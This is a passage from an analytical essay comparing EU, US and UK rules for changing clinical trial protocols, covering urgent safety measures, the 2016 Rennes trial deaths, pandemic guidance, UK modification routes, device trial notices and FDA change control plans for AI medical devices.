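| Add a hospital | Protocol amendment within 30 days after adding the investigator | Yes, for the study at that hospital | 44 days |
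| Issue the yearly update of the investigator's brochure, with no new safety finding | Description and copy in the annual report | Depends on the IRB's policy | None |
| Correct a misspelt word in the protocol | None during the trial | Possibly, by the expedited route | None |

Both systems treat the higher dose as a serious change, but participants in Boston could be taking 20 milligrams within hours of the filing. If an FDA toxicologist notices a problem a week later, the agency can impose a hold, but some people will already have been taking the higher dose for a week.

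The FDA would find it harder to stop the new endpoint. Hospital admissions are a reasonable measure of a heart drug's effect, so the design probably isn't "clearly deficient". The standard also depends on the study's stated objectives, which the sponsor can rewrite in the same amendment. And the sponsor doesn't have to state in the amendment what it already knew about the results.

The FDA has more power over the endpoint later, when it decides whether the trial is good enough evidence to approve the drug. A sponsor that changes its endpoint without asking may finish an expensive trial and find that the agency won't accept the results. This gives drug companies a strong reason to consult the FDA voluntarily, but it matters less to researchers who don't plan to sell anything. In 1983, about a quarter of INDs were commercial, according to the FDA, while 45 percent came from individual researchers.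 The rest were requests from doctors to treat patients with unapproved drugs.

The two systems differ most over the added hospital. In the EU, the sponsor needs Poland's authorisation before the hospital in Kraków can join. In the US, the hospital in Denver can start treating people before the FDA knows it is involved, although an IRB must first independently approve the study there and the sponsor must choose a qualified investigator. The FDA checks the investigator's qualifications afterwards, so an unsuitable doctor could be giving people the drug for a month before the agency receives a name. If the FDA finds a problem, it can ordinarily limit the hold to that doctor's part of the trial.

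The brochure update causes no delay in either system. US rules clearly require the sponsor to include a description and a copy in its annual report, while EU law leaves some doubt about whether the sponsor must notify anyone. If the sponsor had found a serious new risk, it couldn't wait for the annual report and would have to send the FDA and all its investigators a safety report within 15 days of deciding that the finding qualified for reporting.

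Correcting the misspelt word may need more review in the US than in the EU. The FDA doesn't need to be told, but the site needs the IRB's approval for changes to the research. A spelling correction arguably isn't a change to the research, and a sensible IRB would say so in its policy.

### Agreeing and objecting

In the EU, a change to the scientific part of a trial can't go ahead until the lead country has reached a conclusion. In the US, it can go ahead unless the FDA blocks it. So when overworked reviewers do nothing, the sponsor has to wait in the EU, but in the US the change takes effect without a specialist review to protect participants.

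The American system is better than the EU's for urgent improvements that aren't emergencies. If the IRB acts quickly, a new safety test can start within days, while the EU's review can take seven weeks. The FDA also doesn't have to issue a decision on every amendment, so it can concentrate on the ones that worry it.

It works less well for changes with irreversible effects. A hold can stop participants from taking more of a drug, but it can't undo the harm from doses they have already taken. The FDA also needs stronger grounds to impose a hold than a European reviewer needs to ask questions or withhold agreement. This matters less for safety than for study design, because missing information about risks is itself a reason for a hold, while doubts about the design aren't enough.

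The IRB does have to agree, but it may not have the right expertise. In 1981, the FDA asked whether IRBs could take over its review of some INDs. It received more than 200 comments, and no category of respondents favoured giving IRBs sole responsibility. The FDA reported that most of the comments mentioned IRBs' lack of specialised knowledge, especially in toxicology, chemistry and pharmacology. That evidence is old and concerned whole applications, not amendments, but it suggests a weakness in the arrangement. Judging a higher dose takes this kind of knowledge, and the FDA, which employs the specialists, doesn't have to give an opinion before participants take the dose.

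US law also contains a compromise between the two designs. The FDA can declare an IND inactive if, for example, nobody has entered a study under it for two years. To restart, the sponsor must file a protocol amendment and wait 30 days, unless the FDA clears it sooner or imposes a hold. In 1983 the FDA justified this wait by saying that new scientific knowledge might have changed the assessment of the risks. A higher dose or a much larger study under an active IND could also change that assessment, but the agency kept its practice of letting those proceed without a wait. A 30-day wait for the riskiest amendments would give FDA specialists time to object without requiring them to approve every change.

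## When may a trial be changed first and justified afterwards?

When participants are in danger, even a 30-day wait can be too long, so both the EU and the US let researchers change a trial at once and justify the change later. The two exceptions have different tests, and only the EU's wording requires researchers to act.

### The EU rule

Article 54 of the European Union regulation applies when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance between a trial's expected benefits and its risks. The sponsor and the investigator must then take "appropriate urgent safety measures to protect the subjects". They might stop giving the drug, lower the dose or add a blood test. The sponsor must notify the countries concerned of the event and the measures without undue delay and within seven days.

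The seven days run from the date of the measure, not the date of the event. A sponsor that learns of a danger on 1 March and does nothing until 15 March still has until 22 March to give notice, although it has probably broken its duty to act. Other deadlines partly close this gap. Under Article 53, a sponsor must report an unexpected event that affects the trial's benefit-risk balance within 15 days of learning of it. If the event is a suspected unexpected drug reaction, the sponsor reports it to the European Medicines Agency instead, within seven days if it is fatal or life-threatening.

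The event can be something other than a side effect, such as a contaminated batch or a result from another trial showing that the drug doesn't work. After such a result, participants face the same risks as before but can no longer expect to benefit.

The word "event" fits less well when the danger was there from the start, for example because the protocol misstated the dose. Discovering the mistake presumably counts as the event, because otherwise the rule would not protect participants from the worst mistakes in the original protocol.

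Article 54 applies "without prejudice to" the chapters on substantial modifications and safety reporting. Taken literally, this could cancel the exception, since the chapter on modifications forbids substantial changes without approval. A more sensible reading is that the sponsor can act at once but still needs approval to make the measure a lasting part of the protocol. The article sets no deadline for seeking that approval, so a sponsor could in principle leave a "temporary" measure in place for months, though the authorities would know about it and could order a formal change.

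### Stopping and restarting

Often the obvious urgent measure is to stop the trial, which a sponsor can do without permission. Under Article 38, a sponsor that halts a trial because the benefit-risk balance has changed must notify the countries concerned within 15 days, give its reasons and set out follow-up measures. If the halt is also an urgent safety measure, the seven-day limit in Article 54 presumably applies too, so a careful sponsor would notify within seven days.

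Restarting a trial after a safety halt is much harder than halting it. The restart counts as a substantial modification even if the protocol hasn't changed, so the sponsor has to wait for approval, ordinarily for up to 49 days. The likely reason is that reviewers authorised the trial because they thought its benefits justified its risks, and the halt casts doubt on that judgement.

The rules are lighter when a halt has nothing to do with the benefit-risk balance. If a supplier runs out of tablets, the sponsor notifies the authorities within 15 days of stopping and again within 15 days of restarting, but needs no approval. This difference gives sponsors a motive to describe a safety problem as a supply problem. It may also make them hesitate to stop for safety reasons, because a two-day halt could delay the trial by seven weeks.

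The UK addresses the second problem by letting sponsors pause a trial while they find out whether a halt is necessary. Under the safety-event guidance in *Clinical trials for medicines*, from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), sponsors must investigate without delay but don't need permission to resume after a pause. If they conclude that a halt is warranted, they must apply to restart the trial and provide evidence that restarting is safe. This seems a good arrangement to me, since sponsors are more likely to stop early if they can resume a paused trial without permission.

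### The US rule

In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations allows an immediate protocol change if it is "intended to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects". The sponsor must then file a protocol amendment with the FDA and notify the IRB.

The US test covers "apparent" hazards, so if three participants collapse and the sponsor stops the drug, the change is lawful even if the cause turns out to be hospital food. The hazard must also be "immediate", which makes the US test narrower than the EU's. Evidence that a drug may cause cancer in ten years would seriously affect the benefit-risk balance, which is the EU's test, but it is harder to call that hazard immediate.

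IRBs apply a slightly different test. eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations* requires each board to have written procedures to ensure that nobody changes approved research without its agreement, except where "necessary" to eliminate such a hazard. If a sponsor halves the dose when an extra blood test would have been enough, it has met the FDA's wording because it intended to remove the hazard, but it is more doubtful that the change was necessary.

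Under the statement they sign, investigators can change the protocol before telling the sponsor when this is necessary to protect participants' safety, rights or welfare. They can make changes without the IRB's approval only to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard. For example, a doctor who finds that staff are leaving participants' medical records in a public corridor could act before calling the sponsor, but would probably have to ask the IRB first if the remedy required a change to the research.

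The deadlines are hard to find. The rule requires the sponsor to notify the FDA "subsequently" but gives no number of days, and neither does the short note about the exception on the FDA website. For the IRB, the rule refers to a paragraph in eCFR's *Exemptions from IRB requirement*, which sets a limit of five working days. That paragraph is about the emergency use of an experimental product, so sponsors have to apply its deadline to protocol changes. Local practice varies too. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* gives researchers five business days in studies of devices and 14 in all others, which would include drug trials.

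The US exception permits an immediate change but doesn't require one. Other provisions do impose duties. If a sponsor determines that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk, it must discontinue the studies that present the risk as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after deciding that they should end. It must also notify the FDA, every IRB and every investigator who has ever taken part. Investigators are responsible for protecting the participants in their care.

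Still, five working days is a long time in a trial where people take the drug every morning. When a danger calls for a lower dose or an extra test rather than ending the study, US rules contain only a permission to make the change and those general responsibilities.

### The UK deadline and the international guideline

Since 28 April 2026, UK sponsors have had seven calendar days after taking an urgent safety measure to notify the regulator and the ethics committee in writing, up from three, according to the Health Research Authority (HRA). Some older trials may still be on the three-day limit, because MHRA's *Clinical trials regulations transitional arrangements* let their sponsors ask to stay temporarily under the previous safety rules.

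The longer deadline matters less than it seems, because the sponsor also has to telephone the MHRA, which expects a call within three days of the measure and ideally within 24 hours. The MHRA asks what the danger is, what the sponsor did and how many people are affected. It also asks about other trials of the same drug, including any the sponsor knows of that are run by other companies, so a quick call can also protect participants in those trials.

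The written notice must follow even if the MHRA said on the phone that the change didn't seem to qualify as an urgent safety measure. The MHRA then decides whether it was one. If so, the sponsor should apply for a substantial modification within two weeks of the call, and the application can't contain any other changes. During a pandemic that seriously threatens health, the seven-day deadline for the notice becomes "as soon as possible".

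UK law lets sponsors take urgent action before an ethics committee has agreed, but the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, calls for committee oversight before a trial changes. The law firm Burges Salmon notes this tension in its summary, *MRHA publishes raft of guidance on new UK clinical trial regulations*. Where following the declaration would undermine the legal safeguards, the regulator expects sponsors to follow the law and record why.

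*Good Clinical Practice (E6(R3))*, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug research, has a similar exception. Investigators have to follow the protocol except "where necessary to eliminate an immediate hazard(s)" to the people in the trial. When they depart from it for this reason, they should tell the sponsor promptly and report the hazard, the change and any amendment they propose to the ethics committee and, where applicable, to the regulator.

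| | Trigger | Who acts | Duty or permission | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Unexpected event likely to seriously affect the benefit-risk balance | Sponsor and investigator | Duty | 7 days after the measure |
| US | Apparent immediate hazard to participants | Sponsor or investigator | Permission, with separate duties to protect participants | IRB: 5 working days. FDA: no number of days |
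| UK | Immediate hazard to participants' health or safety | Sponsor and investigator | Permission | Call within 3 days, written notice within 7 |
| ICH guideline | Immediate hazard to participants | Investigator | Permission | Sponsor: promptly |

The EU's wording is the best of these on the duty to act, and the American "apparent" is the best trigger. A person who has to decide within an hour can judge whether something looks dangerous much more easily than whether it is likely to seriously affect the benefit-risk balance, which depends on everything else known about the drug.

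### Danger to people and danger to data

The emergency exception protects only participants, whereas approval also protects data. The US, UK and ICH wordings all make this explicit by requiring a hazard to participants.

The EU's wording is harder to apply. Suppose a flaw in the computer system that assigns treatments in a heart drug trial lets doctors guess who will get the drug. Nobody is in physical danger, but each new participant makes the results less trustworthy. The sponsor wants to switch to a different randomisation method that afternoon.

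Article 54 only authorises measures "to protect the subjects", so it does not cover a new randomisation method, which would protect the results. This is true even if the flaw seriously affects the balance of benefit and risk, as it arguably does, because part of a trial's benefit is what the public learns from it, and the public learns nothing from spoiled data. The sponsor can protect participants by halting the trial, so that no more of them are exposed to the drug for no purpose. It then has to apply for the new method in the ordinary way.

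This is reasonable, because the harm from a delay in treating a poisoned participant can't be undone, whereas a delay in fixing the data usually wastes time and money, which the sponsor can limit by stopping recruitment. A sponsor also has the most to gain from acting unsupervised when it repairs data, since it may already have an idea of which repair would favour its drug.

Two kinds of case can look like exceptions. If staff weren't following a sound protocol, they can go back to following it at once, because that isn't a change to the protocol. The other kind is a fault that threatens both the data and the participants' safety. For example, if a batch of blood pressure monitors reads too low, the data are wrong, and doctors may also be giving people the wrong treatment based on those readings. The sponsor can then replace the monitors immediately to protect the participants.

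More often, an urgent measure protects people but damages the data, for instance when participants stop taking the drug halfway through. The law allows this because participants' safety has to prevail over all other interests.

### Breaches and ordinary deviations

An urgent safety measure is a lawful departure from the protocol. Most departures are mistakes.

Suppose three participants miss doses for different reasons. The first had alarming liver results, so her doctor withheld the drug. If that required departing from the protocol, it was an urgent safety measure. The second missed his dose because a nurse forgot, which is an ordinary protocol deviation. Under the ICH guideline, the investigator should document the deviation and, if it is important, explain it and prevent a repeat. The third was one of two hundred participants who went without the drug for a month because a pharmacist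 misread the instructions. This is probably a serious breach, because it may have made the results worthless.

A threat to the data alone can't justify an urgent change, but if it comes from a serious breach, the sponsor still has to report the breach within seven days. Article 52 of the European Union regulation defines a serious breach as one likely to significantly affect either participants' safety and rights or the reliability and robustness of the data.

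The two reports also have different purposes. A report of an urgent safety measure describes something the researchers did deliberately and may want to continue, while a serious breach report describes something that should never have happened. The MHRA warns that a sponsor's failure to report an urgent safety measure may itself be a serious breach.

Some deliberate deviations are not urgent. For example, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes a sponsor and an investigator who agree to enrol one person who doesn't meet all the entry criteria. They need the IRB's approval first, because the person isn't in the trial yet and the protocol poses no immediate hazard to them.

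### Rennes, January 2016

In one of the worst accidents in a European drug trial, researchers gave volunteers another dose after one of them had gone to hospital. The contractor Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474 in healthy volunteers for the Portuguese company Bial, in a Phase 1 study in Rennes, France. In January 2016, six men in one group were taking 50 milligrams a day, the highest repeated dose so far.

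One of the men fell ill on the evening of Sunday 10 January, after his fifth dose, and went to hospital. On Monday morning, the staff gave the other five their sixth dose, and dosing stopped later that day. The company told the French medicines regulator on Thursday 14 January. The man who fell ill first died on 17 January, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms.

The French government's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, investigated and made three main criticisms of how Biotrial and Bial had handled the emergency. Biotrial hadn't found out enough about the sick man's condition before giving the other volunteers their next dose. It also hadn't told them about his illness, so they couldn't reconsider whether to continue. Finally, the companies should have told the regulator sooner.

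The sixth dose may not have made the difference for the other men, who had already taken five, but giving it is hard to defend. On Sunday night, the staff couldn't know whether the drug was to blame, because a healthy man can have a stroke by coincidence. But waiting a day to find out would have done very little harm, while continuing to dose could have killed people if the drug was responsible. A rule that allowed action only when the drug was *probably* responsible would have required too much evidence.

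The EU's earlier directive on trials, then in force, already required sponsors and investigators to take urgent safety measures and to inform the authorities "forthwith". So the researchers in Rennes had the power and the duty to stop, but they lacked information from the hospital and, it seems, a habit of pausing whenever they were unsure.

The late notice would have met today's numerical deadlines. Counting from the halt on 11 January, the seven-day deadline would have fallen on 18 January, the day after the man died. The UK's three-day deadline for a telephone call would have fallen on 14 January, the day the regulator was told. Only the vaguer wording, "without undue delay" in the EU and "ideally within 24 hours" in the UK, calls for faster notice. Sponsors should therefore treat the number of days as an outer limit.

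The second criticism is similar to a provision in the current ICH guideline that participants should hear in a timely manner about anything that might affect their willingness to continue. Participants cannot protect themselves if only the staff know about the measures.

### Spring 2020

Four years later, the exception had to cover a danger that affected thousands of trials at once. COVID-19 made it less safe for participants to travel to a hospital to receive the drugs under test, although the drugs themselves were as safe as before.

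The European Commission, the European Medicines Agency and the national agencies issued joint guidance on 20 March 2020 and revised it twice by the end of April. They confirmed that sponsors could take urgent safety measures without prior notice and inform the authorities and ethics committees as soon as possible afterwards. The guidance discussed replacing hospital visits with telephone or video calls, delivering drugs to participants' homes and suspending recruitment. Changes that affected safety or scientific value but didn't need immediate action still had to go through the ordinary procedure, and sponsors couldn't waive the entry criteria to keep recruiting.

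In its own guidance, published in March 2020, the FDA confirmed that researchers could make changes to limit participants' exposure to the virus without first getting IRB approval or filing an amendment, as long as they reported the changes afterwards. The agency recommended consulting its reviewers about changes to how a trial measured whether the drug worked.

In a heart drug trial, the primary endpoint might be how far participants can walk in six minutes in a hospital corridor. In March 2020, the sponsor of such a trial could cancel the walking test that day, without waiting for approval, because this protected elderly heart patients from COVID-19. The sponsor might well have eventually needed a new primary endpoint, such as a questionnaire about walking, but adopting one would not have protected anyone, so there was time to seek approval first.

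The pandemic also made it less clear what counted as an emergency. In the first week, a telephone visit was an urgent measure against an unexpected event. By the summer, the virus was no longer unexpected, and a sponsor that still relied on the exception for new changes had a weaker case. An emergency power needs a point at which the ordinary rules apply again. Article 54 doesn't provide one, but the UK does through its two-week limit for the follow-up application.

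### Could sponsors abuse the exception?

The sponsor itself decides whether there is an emergency, so it could call an inconvenient part of the protocol dangerous and drop it.

A sponsor would have little reason to invent a hazard to justify most urgent measures, because stopping a drug, lowering the dose or adding tests costs it money and may weaken its evidence. A sponsor that wanted to raise the dose to get a clearer effect couldn't plausibly claim that this removes a hazard.

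Some protective changes would also suit the sponsor. Suppose early results look good, and the company moves everyone on placebo to the drug because it would be wrong to deny them an effective treatment. This ends the comparison while the results favour the drug, which might have looked worse a year later. Reviewers who learn of the change within seven days can object, but they can't restore the comparison group. The best safeguard is the limit on what justifies a change before approval. Being on placebo as planned isn't an immediate hazard in the American sense, and good early results aren't obviously an "unexpected event" in the European one. If the drug really is saving lives, the sponsor can make that case to reviewers and stop recruiting while they consider it.

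Other rules limit what a sponsor can gain by changing a trial first. In the UK, the follow-up application can't include unrelated changes, so a sponsor can't use a real emergency to add an unrelated endpoint. EU countries can suspend a trial or order the sponsor to modify it, and they don't have to ask for the sponsor's opinion first if immediate action is required. In the US, an IRB can suspend its approval of research associated with unexpected serious harm.

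In a letter about research under its own rules, HHS says researchers can act at once to protect people already in a study when new risks require a revised consent form. But they can't enrol anyone else until the IRB has approved the new form and any changes to the protocol. People who haven't joined yet are in no danger from the trial, so enrolling them isn't an emergency. The rule also prevents a sponsor from using an emergency to keep recruiting under a design that nobody has reviewed.

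These limits all depend on the sponsor reporting the measure, and there is little evidence about how sponsors use the exception. Neither Article 54 nor the US provision requires anyone to publish a count of urgent measures. The University of Wisconsin–Madison tells its researchers that such changes should be rare, but this doesn't show how often they happen.

The UK could produce the most useful figures, because its regulator rules on whether each reported measure qualified. The share it rejects would be better evidence of abuse than the total reported, which could be high only because sponsors were careful, or low because researchers hesitated, as they did in Rennes.

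## What do finer classes and changes agreed in advance add?

In the EU, a sponsor must apply for approval whether it adds one hospital to a trial or doubles the dose, and in either case it can wait more than six weeks. Four other systems use finer classes or agreements made in advance. Since 28 April 2026, UK law has divided the changes that need approval into two routes, one faster than the other. US rules for medical device trials let sponsors make some changes immediately if they notify the FDA within five working days. The FDA can also commit itself to a drug trial's design before the trial starts, and it can authorise future changes to an AI-enabled device when it authorises the device.

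### Two routes for substantial modifications in the UK

UK sponsors now sort changes into four classes: Route A substantial modifications, Route B substantial modifications, modifications of an important detail, and minor modifications. An online tool suggests a class based on the sponsor's description of the change, but the sponsor remains responsible for the choice.

Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), Route A uses the EU's test for a substantial modification almost word for word. Adding a placebo group or disbanding the independent committee that monitors the data would normally qualify. The Health Research Authority's *Update to amendment terminology* includes both among its examples of substantial changes.

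Route B has no general test. The regulations list the changes that qualify, on condition that the sponsor has made reasonable enquiries and knows of no new significant safety concern about the drug. The list covers:

- changes that authorities in the EU, the wider European Economic Area or the US have already approved on the basis of the same documents, unless the trial is the drug's first in people
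- seven kinds of change to the protocol, such as a new primary objective, new measurements for the primary endpoint, or a different list of other medicines that participants may take
- four kinds of change to the investigator's brochure or the product summary, such as new animal data that doesn't call for a safety change to the protocol.

The regulator describes Route B as a way to speed up low-risk changes, but a new primary objective is low-risk only for participants' physical safety. A switch of primary endpoint from deaths to walking distance could qualify for Route B even if the sponsor made it after seeing the results, because none of the conditions concerns what the sponsor already knew. The ethics committee would still review the change, and the regulator could choose to assess it fully. But the regulations also let the regulator rely on the sponsor's statement that a change belongs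 in Route B and assess it no further.

The part of the list about foreign approvals has a different weakness. Because the FDA doesn't approve changes to drug trials, MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications in Modifying a Clinical Trial Approval* (2026) accepts evidence that the sponsor filed the amendment, that the waiting period has passed and that the FDA didn't object, but the FDA may never have read the amendment. A sponsor could file an amendment raising the dose in the US, hear nothing for 30 days, and obtain automatic approval from the UK regulator, possibly without specialists in either country having looked at the dose. Relying on an EU approval is safer because reviewers there have to assess a new dose before approving it.

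### How long UK sponsors wait

The UK authorities have 7 days to check that an application is complete and then 35 days to decide, so the ordinary maximum is 42 days, a week less than in the EU. For a Route B change, the regulator answers within 14 days of the completeness check, so the maximum is 21 days if the change doesn't need an ethics opinion. If it does, the sponsor may still wait the full 42 days, because the ethics committee has no fast route.

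When the authorities turn a change down and ask for more information, the sponsor has up to 60 days to reply and the authorities have 10 more to decide, according to the Health Research Authority's *The approvals process for modifications*. The whole process can therefore take up to 112 days, compared with 95 in the EU for an ordinary medicine, though the UK sponsor can shorten it by replying quickly.

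A sponsor that wrongly claims Route B loses little time, because the MHRA tells it within 14 days and moves the application to Route A, where the original 35-day limit still applies. Submitting a Route B change as Route A can cause a longer delay, because the MHRA may declare the application invalid and the sponsor then has to submit it again. Sponsors can combine changes from different classes in one application, but under MHRA's *Modification types* (2026) the whole application follows the change that needs the most scrutiny. A Route B change submitted with a higher dose therefore usually can't use the faster route.

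### Changes that UK sponsors only notify or record

Modifications of an important detail resemble the EU's Article 81(9) changes. The sponsor makes the change and then notifies the authorities, which don't review it or charge a fee. The regulator publishes the full list, so sponsors don't have to guess what matters for supervision. The list includes a new trial title, new contact details, a change of sponsor, and an extension of the trial that doesn't lengthen anyone's treatment with the drug.

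The list also includes adding a hospital, if the sponsor has no additional documents to submit. The Health Research Authority explains that the ethics committee initially reviews the sponsor's arrangements for choosing sites and training investigators. After that, only a significant change to those arrangements needs approval. UK reviewers approve a method for choosing hospitals once, while EU reviewers assess every hospital. The UK approach saves a lot of work if the sponsor follows its method, but no independent reviewer checks beforehand that a particular hospital meets the method's requirements.

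Minor modifications are the remaining changes, such as correcting an error, replacing technical equipment or transporting samples differently. Sponsors can make them at any time but must keep a record, which the authorities can demand, and mention the changes in the cover letter of their next application.

Suppose the heart drug trial from the earlier examples also runs in Leeds and its sponsor wants the same five changes there.

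| Change | UK class | Ordinary maximum wait in the UK | Ordinary maximum wait in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose from 10 to 20 milligrams and revise the consent form | Route A, unless it qualifies through a foreign approval | 42 days | 49 days |
| Replace deaths with hospital admissions as the primary endpoint | Probably Route B | 42 days with ethics review | 49 days |
| Add a hospital, with no additional documents | Important detail | None | 44 days |
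| Issue the yearly update of the investigator's brochure, with no new safety finding | Route B | 21 days, or 42 with ethics review | None |
| Correct a misspelt word in the protocol | Minor | None | None |

An update to the investigator's brochure that doesn't change the assessment of risks and benefits needs no approval in the EU, but it is on the UK's Route B list. Adding classes can therefore increase review as well as reduce it, depending on what lawmakers put in each class.

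### Notice within five days in device trials

US trials of devices such as catheters and pacemakers follow a stricter rule than drug trials. The eCFR's *Supplemental applications* (21 CFR 812.35) normally requires a sponsor to get FDA approval, and IRB approval where appropriate, before changing the plan. The FDA reviews applications for changes within 30 days. The rule has three exceptions.

The first exception allows researchers to depart from the plan in an emergency to protect a participant's life or physical well-being, and the sponsor must report this within five working days of learning of it. The second allows minor changes to consent materials, labelling, monitoring procedures and a few other items to wait for the annual report, as long as they don't affect the data, the soundness of the plan or participants. The third allows a sponsor to change the protocol or the device and notify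 the FDA within five working days of the change.

To use the five-day notice for a protocol change, the sponsor must determine that the change doesn't affect any of the following:

- the validity of the data, or the balance of risk and benefit on which the FDA based its approval
- the scientific soundness of the plan
- the rights, safety or welfare of participants.

A change to the device itself has a different test. It must respond to information gathered during the trial, and it can't significantly alter the design or the basic principles of operation.

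The sponsor needs "credible information" to support its decision, such as published research, animal tests or data from the trial. For a protocol change, the sponsor has to summarise this information in the notice and assess how the change affects the study design and the planned statistics. The sponsor therefore justifies the change before making it, although the FDA sees the justification afterwards.

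Taken literally, this test, like the EU's, would require approval for changes that make participants safer. The FDA reads it more sensibly in *Changes or Modifications During the Conduct of a Clinical Investigation* (2001), which generally allows sponsors to increase safety protections or the frequency of check-ups without prior FDA approval. For example, a device sponsor that wants to see participants every month instead of every two months can start straight away and send a notice.

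The FDA also considers why a sponsor wants a new endpoint. Its examples of changes that need prior approval include swapping the primary and secondary endpoints because the trial seems likely to miss the primary one, and narrowing the trial to a subgroup in which the device appears to be working better. Adding an endpoint beside the original one, however, may not need approval if collecting the data creates no new risk. These examples come closer than the EU or UK definitions to separating honest improvements from attempts to rescue a failing trial.

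For device changes, the class can depend on a test result rather than the size of the change. In another FDA example, a manufacturer wants to alter the inner diameter of a catheter. It first looks for new types of risk, which would require prior approval. If it finds none, it tests the new catheter. If liquid still flows at the intended rate, the manufacturer can make the change and send a notice. If the flow is too low, it has to adjust the design or apply for approval.

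The sponsor classifies its own changes, but the FDA reviews each notice within 30 days and can object that the change needed approval. This is a call-in power, which lets a reviewer demand a full application for a change that the sponsor has only given notice of. The agency intends to use it only when a change could endanger patients, the soundness of the study or the validity of the data. Its guidance bases the power on a paragraph that is not in the current rule. That probably makes little difference, because a change that fails the criteria for notice legally needed approval from the start.

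### Agreeing on a design before the trial starts

A special protocol assessment lets a drug company find out before an expensive trial begins whether the FDA considers the trial's design good enough. The company submits a complete protocol with specific questions, and the FDA aims to answer within 45 days. If they agree, the FDA commits itself in writing.

Under the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the agency's agreement with a sponsor covers only critical elements of the design, such as who may take part, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analyses. It doesn't guarantee that the agency will approve the drug. A sponsor that fails to reach agreement can still run the trial.

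Once testing has begun, the law allows a change to the agreement only if the FDA and the sponsor agree to it in writing, or if the director of the reviewing division decides that a "substantial scientific issue" has come to light since testing began, and that nobody can judge whether the drug is safe or effective without resolving it. The FDA's examples of such issues include new data that cast doubt on whether an endpoint matters to patients, a safety problem that emerges in similar drugs, and a change in how doctors diagnose the disease. False statements or omissions by the sponsor can also count.

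The timing matters because the sponsor relies on the agreement. Before the trial, the FDA can raise a doubt with little harm to anyone, and the sponsor can choose another design. Afterwards, the sponsor has spent money and participants have taken risks, so the agreement would give the sponsor little assurance if the FDA could withdraw over a doubt it had always had. But an agreement that could never be broken would be worse, because participants could keep joining a trial after scientists had learned that its endpoint was meaningless. There would then be no good reason to ask them to take the risk.

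The FDA's exception covers issues that come from new data or from "a reevaluation or improved understanding" of existing knowledge. The agency could therefore withdraw its commitment after rethinking evidence it had from the beginning. This protects participants if the agency made a mistake, but it makes the commitment less secure for the sponsor.

Before withdrawing, the division director has to notify the sponsor in writing, explain the reasons and offer a meeting. The agency may consult outside experts. The sponsor gets another chance to meet after the decision and can then use the formal dispute procedure.

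The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997, when a law created them, and 2016, and it withdrew less than 1 percent. Even one withdrawal can be costly, though. In 2013, the agency cancelled an agreement with Amarin about wider use of its drug Vascepa, according to the contract research company Premier Research. Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Special Protocol Rescissions Get U.S. Capitol, Venture Capital Attention* reports that investors then lobbied for more openness about withdrawals. A withdrawal in 2013 appears to have prompted their campaign. A committee of the House of Representatives also wanted the FDA to justify withdrawals better.

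The FDA also no longer has to honour the agreement if the sponsor changes the endpoint or the population without the agency's consent. This gives the sponsor a further reason to ask before making the changes that matter most for the data. Editorial changes typically don't affect the agreement.

### Authorising future changes to an AI device

AI developers often want to retrain or extend their software after it goes on sale. If each significant update to a medical device needed a new application to the FDA, patients might have to use an outdated version for a long time. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead describe future changes in the original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. These plans apply to devices on the market, whereas the other three systems apply to trials.

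A plan has three parts. The description of modifications states what the manufacturer may change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* explains that the modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make any change covered by the plan without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that other modifications may still need one.

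In 2024, for example, the FDA authorised Fibresolve together with a change plan. This software, made by the American company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scans. Under the plan, IMVARIA added a second AI model that also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and kept the old model for patients whose records lack that information.

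Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 37 of the 83 and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 34 and 188 for the old version. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan only required the company to show that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse. For the share of patients with the disease who were identified, the plausible range ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed.

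Ten points is a generous margin for software that found only 41 percent of the sick patients to begin with. An update that was a few points worse could pass, and if three in a row each lost four points, the share would fall from 41 to 29 percent. Comparisons with the previous version would miss this gradual decline. The same problem arises when a dose rises in small steps. The plan guards against the decline by also requiring every version to meet the original targets, which include finding more than 30 percent of sick patients and clearing more than 80 percent of the others.

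The company, some of whose staff took part in the study, tested the new version on patients it had already used to test the first. Using the same cases makes the comparison fair. But if the company keeps testing updates on these patients, its developers may gradually learn what works for this group in particular, and the results will become less reliable.

A plan also helps only with changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses adding such plans to EU device law, notes that developers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. Vague descriptions would cover more unforeseen changes, but then the FDA would be authorising changes without knowing what they were. The EU AI Act already has a similar exception for predetermined changes.

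### Comparing the four

| System | Who classifies a change | What triggers review | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK trial rules | The sponsor, though the regulator can move a change from Route B to Route A | A likely substantial impact, or a place on the Route B list | Up to 42 days, or 21 for a Route B change without ethics review |
| US device trials | The sponsor, though the FDA can object later | Any change outside the exceptions | 30 days for approval, no wait for a five-day notice |
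| Special protocol assessment | The FDA and the sponsor define the critical elements together | A change to a critical element, or a substantial scientific issue | 45 days for the agreement, and a target of 45 for later changes |
| Predetermined change control plan | The FDA authorises the permitted changes, and the manufacturer decides whether an update fits | A significant change outside the plan | No wait for the FDA once an update passes the agreed tests |

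Under both trial systems, sponsors still judge a change when they already want to make it. With a special protocol assessment or a change plan, reviewers help decide how changes will be classified before the developer knows which classification would suit it. This takes more work at the start, some of it on changes that nobody ever makes.

### Evidence on delay and mistakes

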